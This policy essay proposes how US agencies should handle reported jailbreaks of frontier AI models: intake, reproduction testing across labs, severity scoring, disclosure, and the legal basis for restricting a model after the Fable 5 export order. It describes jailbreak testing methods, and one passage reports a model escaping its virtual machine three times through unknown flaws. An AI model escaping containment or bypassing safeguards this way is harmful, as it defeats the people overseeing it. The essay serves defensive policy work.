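Resilient Cyber argues that OWASP's AIVSS project is the most natural place for a common standard. Its author discloses being a founding member of the project. The essay's comparison with software is fair, because CVSS is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, rather than by the companies whose products it scores. The founding members of AIVSS also include people from NIST, the NSA, CISA and several AI companies, though their membership does not mean their employers endorse the project.

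An independent body would improve the grading rules but not necessarily the scores. Most of the argument over a serious jailbreak will be about capability gain, which a developer could still understate by choosing weak test material or a generous baseline. Someone other than the developer should score at least capability gain. CAISI has the skills to do this, but it is part of the department that shut Fable 5 down, so it should remove any dangerous details from its comparison and publish the rest.

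Labs would also have to agree to use the scale on their own models. Google and Microsoft helped Anthropic draft it, but that does not commit them to using it. Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and invited criticism.

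## Receiving, verifying and sharing a report inside government

Some office must receive a jailbreak report and reproduce the finding before anyone outside the developer can score the jailbreak's capability gain. In June, CNAS proposed a standing process that would give this job to CAISI and the NSA. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, judge its severity, share the results with other agencies and authorize public disclosure. They would also meet the labs every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

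The government already takes most of these steps for ordinary software flaws. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* describes how the agency catalogs a report, analyzes the flaw with the vendor, helps arrange a fix and publishes the details. The government has some of the skills needed to handle flaws in models but no standing process for doing so.

| Step | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
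|---|---|---|
| Log the report | CISA catalogs it and checks for duplicates | No office has this duty, though CERT/CC has accepted some |
| Name a lead | CISA, often working through CERT/CC | None |
| Protect secrets | CISA withholds the reporter's name on request | Depends on who receives the report |
| Reproduce the finding | CISA analysts and the vendor | CAISI can, if the developer cooperates |
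| Test other products | Coordinators ask other vendors to check | No standing arrangement |
| Tell others | CISA notifies users through several channels | Case by case |
| Publish | CISA, together with the reporter and vendor | No agreed rule |

### Logging the report and keeping its secrets

The lead office should give every finding one case number and keep that number when the case moves to another agency. A lab might report a jailbreak to Emil Michael's planned warning system at the Pentagon while a researcher reports the same jailbreak to CERT/CC, and officials could easily count it twice. In June, at least five companies called officials after Amazon did. A log would have shown whether any of them had found something of its own.

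CISA normally gives the vendor the reporter's name but withholds it if asked. It also tells the reporter about significant changes in a case without revealing what the vendor said in confidence. Both rules would suit model flaws, except that the lead office should withhold the name by default, because a developer can ban the reporter's account. The developer would still need session numbers to find the reporter's attempts in its logs, and those numbers identify the account. Before handing over these numbers, the lead office could ask the developer to promise not to ban the reporter.

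The office must also avoid exposing the technique by mistake. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris points out that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. The office should store working jailbreaks on a separate system that only the testers can open and that logs each time they do.

### Reproducing the finding

Testers need enough attempts to find a technique that works only occasionally. If it succeeds with probability *p* in each new session, the chance that *n* sessions all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the testers need

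*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

An official would need only four attempts to have a 95% chance of reproducing, at least once, a technique like Ines's, which worked in 31 of 50 sessions. A technique that works 5% of the time would take 59 attempts, and an official who stopped after ten would miss it about 60% of the time. A low success rate does not make a technique harmless, because an attacker with automated tools can easily make hundreds of attempts.

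Testers may also fail to reproduce a technique because the developer has already changed its classifiers. As soon as a report arrives, the lead office should ask the developer to preserve the configuration the reporter tested. The testers can then run the technique on both that version and the current one. They should also try variants, because a fix that blocks one wording may not block a close paraphrase.

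Testing a jailbroken agent is risky. *Policy Pulse* describes an August experiment in which Artem Dinaburg, of the security firm Trail of Bits, told a preview of GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to confine the software inside it. The model escaped three times in about 12 hours of autonomous work, the last time using three previously unknown flaws. It failed to escape from a stricter kind of virtual machine but crashed the host. A government laboratory should therefore reproduce agentic jailbreaks on isolated hardware with no connection to other networks.

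### Testing the other labs' models

The testers should next give the other leading models the same task, once as a plain request and once with the bypass. If the models refuse the plain request and the bypass fails, only the first lab has the weakness. If the bypass works on them too, several labs share the weakness and should fix it together. If they do the task when asked plainly, the bypass adds little on that task, and the testers should try a harder one before closing the case.

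The government could have learned a lot from this in June. A Resilient Cyber newsletter reports that the behavior Amazon had reported in Fable 5 also appeared in every frontier model Amazon tested, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and its own. If so, officials needed another reason to restrict only Anthropic, such as test results showing that Fable 5 could do tasks that rival models could not.

Testing a secret jailbreak on a hosted model can leak it, because every prompt passes through the company's servers. American labs could agree not to keep or read the test traffic, or let CAISI run their models in a classified facility. Using a Chinese company's hosted service is riskier, so testers should run open-weight copies of Chinese models on government machines when such copies exist.

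Because CAISI's agreements are voluntary, a lab could refuse to cooperate when a test might embarrass it. *Policy Pulse* reports that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill introduced on August 27, would impose requirements on the government's AI testing agreements. The bill's sponsors had not released its text by early September. It would be useful for the bill to require labs to help test reported vulnerabilities within a few days.

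### Telling others and publishing

Few people need the jailbreak technique. The developers whose models have the weakness need it to build a fix, and the NSA needs it to check whether a foreign state is already using it. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model need a written summary of the results and their limits. If a fix will take weeks, CISA can warn likely targets about the kind of attack to expect without describing the jailbreak.

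After the Hugging Face breach, Moussouris argued that labs and government evaluators need to be able to tell affected parties when an agent has escaped, ideally before it harms them.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA "authorize" public disclosure. That makes sense for what the government publishes, but a private researcher doesn't ordinarily need federal permission to describe her own work, and a rule requiring it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. CISA's approach is more realistic. CISA negotiates a disclosure date with the vendor and the reporter. If the vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even if there is no patch. For a jailbreak, the lead office could publish the same kind of summary that Ines did, leaving out the jailbreak's wording.

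### What Gold Eagle does

Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in the Treasury Department, is the closest thing the government has built to a system for handling reports of model vulnerabilities. Section 2(d) of the White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House launched it on July 14, 12 days late. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates their searches for software vulnerabilities so that they don't all scan the same code. It also checks what they find, decides what to fix first and helps distribute patches.

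It is not entirely clear who runs Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at launch that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. In September, the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managers.

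Reports go through VINCE, a case-handling platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also operates CERT/CC. The White House first described VINCE as the intake system, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In August, CISA said that Gold Eagle first screens reports and removes duplicates, and that those meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

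The White House did not say at launch how many vulnerabilities Gold Eagle had received, and the government does not appear to have published any figures since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports the program has handled or whether it has sped up any repairs.

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI models find in software, and its public mandate does not cover jailbreaks of the models themselves. Section 2(d) mentions only software vulnerabilities, while section 3 covers the models. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, by the law firm K&L Gates in the National Law Review, describes the two tracks as separate. Ordinary software flaws around a model would still qualify, such as the faulty package proxy in the Hugging Face breach or a server bug that exposed weights. CERT/CC might also accept a report of a jailbreak, as it did in 2025, but Gold Eagle would not then have to reproduce the jailbreak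 or test it on other models.

### Moussouris's criticism

Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse could help if it checked reports and removed duplicates before they reached the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Her main complaint is that the government has concentrated on finding flaws, when fixing them is the slow part. She compares a disclosure program that lacks an internal repair process to "an organism without a digestive system."

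Moussouris cites Anthropic's disclosure dashboard as evidence of the bottleneck. It showed 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid reports, and she complained in July that it had not been updated since May 22. By August 26, according to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 421. The patched share rose from about 6% to 18%, though the number of unpatched flaws also grew. Moussouris was right about the bottleneck, but maintainers may be getting faster at patching.

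She also objects that Gold Eagle can coordinate only the people who join it, that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like, and that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target for spies. She told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts to handle a program this size, and that the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships to coordinate disclosure.

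No official seems to have answered her directly. CISA has said that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them, which partly addresses her worry about overlap. On capacity, Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports. This may help with sorting, but Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step in its own disclosures. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the concern about validation is somewhat outdated because companies have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Both may be right, since even a real flaw takes a person time to check and fix. Nobody has publicly answered her point about the Treasury.

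### When an agency would rather use the flaw

A government that learns of a flaw can get it fixed, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The NSA has an interest in both, since it protects classified systems and breaks into foreign ones. CNAS's proposed process would give the NSA every serious jailbreak reported.

The government settles this conflict for software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in a charter in November 2017. When an agency finds or acquires a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, it submits the flaw to an interagency board and recommends disclosing or restricting it. The board includes the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. A National Security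 Council official chairs the board, and the NSA runs its secretariat.

The board's members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement. They also weigh the likely harm to American companies and to relations with allies. They try to agree and vote if they can't, and an agency that loses can appeal within the National Security Council system. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year.

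It is unclear whether this process covers jailbreaks. The charter defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness in a model's safeguards, but it excludes the misuse of a device's existing features. An agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak secret could argue that a cleverly worded prompt is that kind of misuse, and never submit it to the process.

The reasons for keeping a jailbreak secret also differ from those for keeping a software vulnerability secret. The NSA gains little by secretly jailbreaking an American model, since it can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. But the same technique might work on a Chinese model, or let the NSA take over an agent that a foreign ministry has built on an American model. Fixing the American models could alert the foreign users and close off that opportunity. The NSA might also be watching a foreign state use the jailbreak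 and not want to reveal that it knows.

The 2017 charter exempts some reports, and CISA relies on that exemption to promise that its partners in the process cannot rule on reports it collects under its disclosure policy. This helps researchers because the NSA and the CIA cannot vote to leave their findings unfixed. CAISI does not appear to offer an equivalent promise. It is also unclear whether CISA's promise covers a report that Gold Eagle, which the Pentagon helps manage, has received but not yet passed to VINCE.

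The simplest remedy is to extend CISA's promise to every office that accepts reports about models, because an outsider who reports a jailbreak expects someone to fix it. If telling the developer at once would expose an active intelligence operation, a senior official outside the intelligence agencies could give written approval for a delay of a few days. Jailbreaks that agencies discover on their own should go through the equities process, and its charter should explicitly include them. American companies and agencies rely on these models too, so leaving a serious weakness open will usually do more harm than closing it, though the NSA may object that it would lose useful tools.

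### The information-sharing law

Labs may also hesitate to send the government evidence that a lawyer could later use against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures under its terms. It also limits antitrust claims over sharing between companies, exempts the information from public-records requests, and requires companies to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gold Eagle's system for exchanging information relies on the law's liability protections.

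The law covers some model vulnerabilities more clearly than others. It applies to methods of defeating a "security control," which it defines as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A flaw that exposes model weights clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a jailbreak does, because a safety classifier mostly protects other people's systems rather than the lab's own. In most cases, the law also protects a lab from liability for sending data to the government only if the lab uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel, so a lab that emailed a jailbreak to CAISI might not be protected. The law does not protect researchers for the methods they use to find a flaw, so it is no substitute for a safe harbor.

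The protections are also temporary. Congress let the law lapse twice before late November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A September funding bill extended it to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The House has passed a defense bill that would renew it through 2035, and 35 business associations asked negotiators on November 1 to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

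If the law lapsed, sharing would still be legal, but lawyers would have to review each report more cautiously, which could delay an urgent report by days. The House provision would also add a definition of AI to the law. Congress could use the same amendment to cover methods of defeating a model's safeguards and to protect reports sent to CAISI.

### Which office should lead

| Candidate | Skill | Capacity | Independence | Researchers' trust |
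|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models and their safeguards | About two evaluations a month up to May 2026 | Part of Commerce, which imposed the June order | Works mainly with labs, not outside reporters |
| CISA | Coordinates disclosure; little public record of testing models | Cut back under the current administration | Has a defensive mission | Long relationships, especially through CERT/CC |
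| NSA | Knows most about foreign states | Large | Also collects intelligence; part of the Pentagon | Probably low, especially abroad |
| New office | Would have to recruit | None at first | Congress could protect its director | Would have to earn it |

CNAS's pairing of CAISI and the NSA combines the two most relevant kinds of expertise. But many researchers would hesitate to send a working attack to an intelligence agency, and the NSA belongs to the department Anthropic is fighting in court. The NSA can contribute without running the process. The lead office would ask it whether any foreign state has the technique or would be helped by the finding, and how confident it is in both answers.

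CISA is the better choice to receive reports and manage cases, with CERT/CC as the public contact and CAISI running the tests. CISA already has a disclosure policy, a promise about the equities process and the channel that the information-sharing law favors. Alex Stamos, who organized the June letter against the export controls, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships instead of recreating its work elsewhere. Dividing the work between CISA and CAISI risks the kind of confusion officials caused in June, so one named CISA official should own each case until it closes and have the authority to set CAISI's testing deadline.

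That arrangement depends on CISA having enough staff. If Congress or the president won't provide them, CAISI should lead, because an office that can reproduce a jailbreak but manages cases clumsily is more useful than one that can only forward the report. CAISI would then need to publish a reporting policy like CISA's and withhold its test results from the Commerce officials who decide on export controls until testing was finished. A new office could be more independent than either, but Congress would have to create it, and hiring people who can test frontier models would take time. In the meantime, CISA, CAISI and the NSA could establish the same procedure through a written agreement, without a new law.

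## Choosing a response and the legal power to restrict a model

After testers have reproduced a jailbreak and determined what capabilities it adds, officials and the developer must decide how to respond. In June the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and within a day it imposed a license requirement covering every foreign user. CNAS lists several milder options and argues that the response should get stronger and faster as the risk rises.

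### From a patch to a full withdrawal

CNAS doesn't specify which response fits which risk. The table shows one possible way to match them, using levels CJS-1 (Low) to CJS-4 (Critical) of Anthropic's draft severity scale.

| Response | When it makes sense | Cost to defenders and users | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix by the developer | Any real capability gain (CJS-1 and up) | More false alarms on similar requests | The developer loosens the filter as it becomes more accurate |
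| Wider safeguard changes | Paraphrases of the jailbreak keep working (CJS-2 and up) | Safeguards block whole kinds of ordinary work, such as debugging | The developer relaxes them in stages and retests each time |
| Access by verified identity | Experts gain a lot and a fix is weeks away (CJS-3) | Paperwork and less privacy; students, freelancers and foreign researchers may not qualify | The fix passes a retest |
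| Hardening of likely targets | Officials can identify the targets (CJS-3 and up), or nobody can withdraw the model | Money and staff time for the targets, almost nothing for the model's users | The targets have installed their patches |
| Partial suspension | CJS-3 or CJS-4 with no quick fix | Some users lose access, or all users lose one function | The fix passes a stated test, or the order expires |
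| Full withdrawal | CJS-4, with attacks under way or close and no narrower measure that would stop them | Everyone loses the model, including defenders | The same, with an earlier expiry date |

The choice of response depends on how long each one takes as well as on the severity of the jailbreak. A developer can switch off a function in minutes, but Anthropic took 18 days to announce its new classifier. For a dangerous jailbreak, it may be best to start with a short partial suspension and replace it with something milder once a fix is ready. For example, Anthropic could have temporarily sent all code-repair requests to the older Opus 4.8, where it now sends the requests its new classifier blocks. Programmers would have had worse help, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

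Identity checks work better against criminals than against states, since an intelligence service can set up a front company to pass them. The checks still make each new account harder to open and leave a trail for investigators.

Hardening can accompany any of the other responses, and it is the main option for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, thinks the government should concentrate on securing computer systems. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine." Ball and Frazier would pay for some hardening from CISA's response fund. But the agency's director would first have to find that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently, so the money might arrive too late for repairs that take a long time.

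Rasser (2026) proposes a similar scale of responses in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring. A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass would lead to temporary restrictions, controlled access and mandatory repairs. Only an acute national security threat would trigger an emergency order.

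Amazon's finding belongs on the lowest rung by Anthropic's account and near the top by David Sacks's. Even a place near the top wouldn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because the bypass concerned the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from Mythos's abilities, and the partners using Mythos 5 already had permission to use those abilities. Officials had separate worries about who some of the partners were, but they could have addressed those by restricting particular partners.

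The full withdrawal did considerable harm. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. An article in Lawfare describes a Japanese lab that advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Rasser worries that each unpredictable pause pushes customers toward cheaper Chinese models. Nobody seems to have measured how many switched, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

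### What the Commerce letter required

Bloomberg obtained the June 12 letter, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The requirement would last "until further notice."

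This was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for some transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public rulemaking. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter:

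- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports a concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation is aimed at particular countries. The license requirement applied equally to every foreign person in the world, including a British hospital and the Chinese army, and the firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation this way.

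The statute allows interim controls on technologies that agencies have identified through an interagency process with public notice. Four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that "is informed" letters, unlike licenses, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may well describe the bureau's normal practice, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce could treat Fable 5 as an emerging technology without following the process in the statute.

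### How a limit on foreigners became a global shutdown

Anthropic could probably have complied with a ban on exports to foreign territory by blocking connections from abroad, though some users would have disguised their location. The deemed export rule was harder to satisfy, because it depends on who a user is and applies even inside the United States.

The regulations generally treat anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person. A French engineer in Boston is a foreign person if she has a work visa, but not if she has a green card. Her internet address shows roughly where she is, but not her immigration status.

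Guessing which users were US citizens would have put Anthropic at legal risk. The Justice Department has pointed out in a court filing that willfully violating an export control order is a crime, and the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties even for honest mistakes. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, and checking their documents would have taken weeks at best. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that US citizens could in theory have kept using the models, but that in practice the order worked as a blanket ban.

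### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things Commerce might be controlling, each subject to different law: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

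Some outputs might also qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Instructions for building certain attack tools could fit that definition. But the letter restricted the models, not particular outputs, and it did not name the controlled items that such outputs would help someone build.

That leaves access through an API (the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model). In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the software or its underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. But Congress sometimes passes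 laws just to remove doubt, so the bill supports that reading without proving it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model an export. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs do this, and the government would likely argue that access might therefore amount to a slow release of the technology. The essay compares access to sharing object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

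The analogy is a good reading of the rules, but the government has a better case on the facts. An article in Just Security argues that an adversary can benefit from a model's capabilities without having its weights. Someone could ask an American model for missile guidance code through an ordinary web page. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate remote access, but it doesn't show that Congress has already done so.

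Lawyers differed somewhat on how legally weak the order was. Rozenshtein, writing on June 15, called the legal framework "at least facially plausible." Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." They may have differed partly because Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter and had to infer its legal basis.

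### Free speech, evidence and the lawsuit that ended early

Bullock also doubts that the order would survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts have protected published computer code as speech, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software. Anthropic's customers could also argue that they have a right to receive what the model writes. The government would probably answer that it was restricting what a tool can do, not speech. A judge could avoid the First Amendment question by ruling that the export statute doesn't cover access.

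The lack of written evidence is a simpler objection. By Anthropic's account, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak when the letter arrived. The letter explained how to apply for a license, but Anthropic couldn't easily argue against an unwritten finding. Courts often let officials act before a hearing in a real emergency, as long as one follows promptly. Anthropic instead spent two weeks negotiating with the officials who had issued the order.

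Legion LegalTech sued on June 23. Rasser considers the major questions doctrine its most important argument. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide something of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February. The export statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger like Legion generally has to show that Commerce had no power to act at all or that it violated the Constitution.

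No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. In an export license case, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal as moot because the State Department had agreed to end the disputed policy. Courts make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to happen again to the same party, but Legion could not have been sure of qualifying. An agency can therefore issue a doubtful order, withdraw it after two or three weeks, and use the same legal theory again. Kessler told the House committee that labs now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal."

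### The best defense of the order

An essay in Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. This was a criticism, but speed is also the government's best argument. If officials honestly believed that a foreign service could use Fable 5 for serious attacks, a rule that took six months would have been useless, whereas an "is informed" letter took effect the same afternoon.

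The letter was also confidential. A public rule describing the dangerous behavior might have told attackers what to try before Anthropic had a fix.

Most importantly, the government had few alternatives. Ball and Frazier had concluded in May that the Defense Production Act was an unlikely basis for even a mandatory test, and that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act fit even worse. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials," which might include what a model writes. The June 2 executive order barred the use of its testing scheme as a licensing requirement. So if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, as officials say it did, the government could either leave it available or stretch the export rules to cover it.

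Kessler also defended the decision, denying that Commerce had acted on a phone call. He said it had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and cited CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. The pressure did produce a fix, and Anthropic might otherwise have taken much longer to address a finding it considered minor.

This is a decent argument for acting quickly but a weaker one for how the government acted. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the technique, so keeping it from the public was no reason to give Anthropic so little in writing. A letter aimed at certain countries would have stopped few state hackers, since they can pose as Americans, and that may help explain why officials did not write one. But hackers could evade a rule based on nationality in the same way, so the letter could stop them only if Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. Congress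 gave Commerce power over exports, and using it in a way that ends domestic sales is a stretch even when the danger is real.

Commerce also had a fairer way to use the same law. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the export control list. Every lab could then see which models were covered. Publishing a control would take longer than sending a letter, so the government would still need another measure for the first few days, and Commerce would still have to show that access to a model is an export.

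### The commerce secretary or a judge

Congress could replace the export letter with a power written specifically for restricting models. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or only while the model lacks a specified safeguard.

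The secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, she must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, she must explain why in writing. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and she can't issue another one on the same facts. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, though she can renew it with a new finding.

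Every order must state what would end it. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the secretary must answer within 14 days. The developer can also request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order. The secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. She must give the developer the information she relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June, but the secretary may pick the hearing officer, and the bill generally keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one exists. Commerce could therefore have imposed the whole 18-day shutdown under section 8 without review by a judge. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 8 is the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce might claim that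 another export letter rested on a different ground, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence.

Under Anthropic's October draft, a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. Commerce would be the only federal agency that could request a suspension, and it would have to do so in the federal district court in Washington. As Baker Botts summarizes the draft, Commerce would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

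Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that anyway, but adding a sentence to the draft would remove the doubt. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

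The draft is narrower than what Anthropic asked for in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a framework in which governments could block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm," which need not be imminent. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl story that Anthropic has also objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power in a Senate bill. The June order is the obvious explanation for this caution. Having lost its best products overnight, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, though it also has a commercial interest in the judge ruling against restrictions.

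A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to another department, Homeland Security. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That duty would be useful under any of these plans, because an order to suspend one function does little good if the developer has no way to suspend it.

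### When a foreign state is already using the exploit

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set the threshold at $1 billion or 50 casualties. Some attacks by foreign governments would meet it. NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. But much of what foreign intelligence services do is spying. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in 2020, Russian intelligence broke into several federal agencies and about a hundred companies. Nobody died, and the House bill counts only property damage, which may not include stolen secrets. The bill also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so 40 separate thefts of $50 million each, totaling $2 billion, would not qualify.

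The timing of the harm is another difficulty. Suppose a foreign military unit uses a jailbreak of Alder's model to find flaws in water plants, installs hidden access in 30 of them, and waits. It may attack in a year or never. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could reasonably find that the harm is not near-term. The House bill handles this case better because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and hidden access to a water plant is arguably a present risk of a later disaster.

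Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours and read classified evidence in private. But preparing a detailed case on damage and casualties would take longer, especially when Commerce has known about the exploit for only a day. In an emergency, intelligence law lets the attorney general approve surveillance before applying to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, as long as the application follows within seven days. Congress could similarly let Commerce order a partial suspension for seven days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it.

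In many cases the government would not need an order. A developer that finds evidence in its logs of a foreign army using its model will usually block the accounts and start on a fix the same day. The legal bar therefore matters mainly when the developer and the government disagree, as they did in June and are likely to do again.

The threshold in both bills seems about right for a full withdrawal and too high for anything less. It makes little sense to require a risk of 50 casualties before the government can make a lab check identities for a month. Congress could set a lower threshold for partial measures, such as credible evidence that a foreign state is using a technique that gives it a substantial gain. Officials might abuse a lower threshold to harass a company they dislike. A seven-day limit and review by a judge would reduce most of that risk, though even a short suspension could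 badly hurt a lab in the week of a launch.

### What a fair procedure needs

The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on June 18, two from each party, asked a dozen questions. They wanted to know, among other things, what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. A fair procedure would make officials answer those questions before or soon after they act:

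1. Officials give written reasons that identify the model, the technique and the harm they expect. Engineers can't fix a problem that reaches them as a vague warning, and a judge can't review one.
2. The developer gets time to answer, normally a few days. It knows its own logs and safeguards better than anyone in government.
3. Testers try the technique on rival models and officials apply the same standard to the results. Otherwise a restriction may only move attackers to another product.
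4. An emergency route lets officials act first. They have to write down why they couldn't wait, choose the narrowest measure that would work, and set an early expiry date.
5. Someone who didn't issue the order reviews it within days. The government has to justify the order, because it holds the evidence.
6. The order states a test for restoring access, with a deadline for the government to run it.

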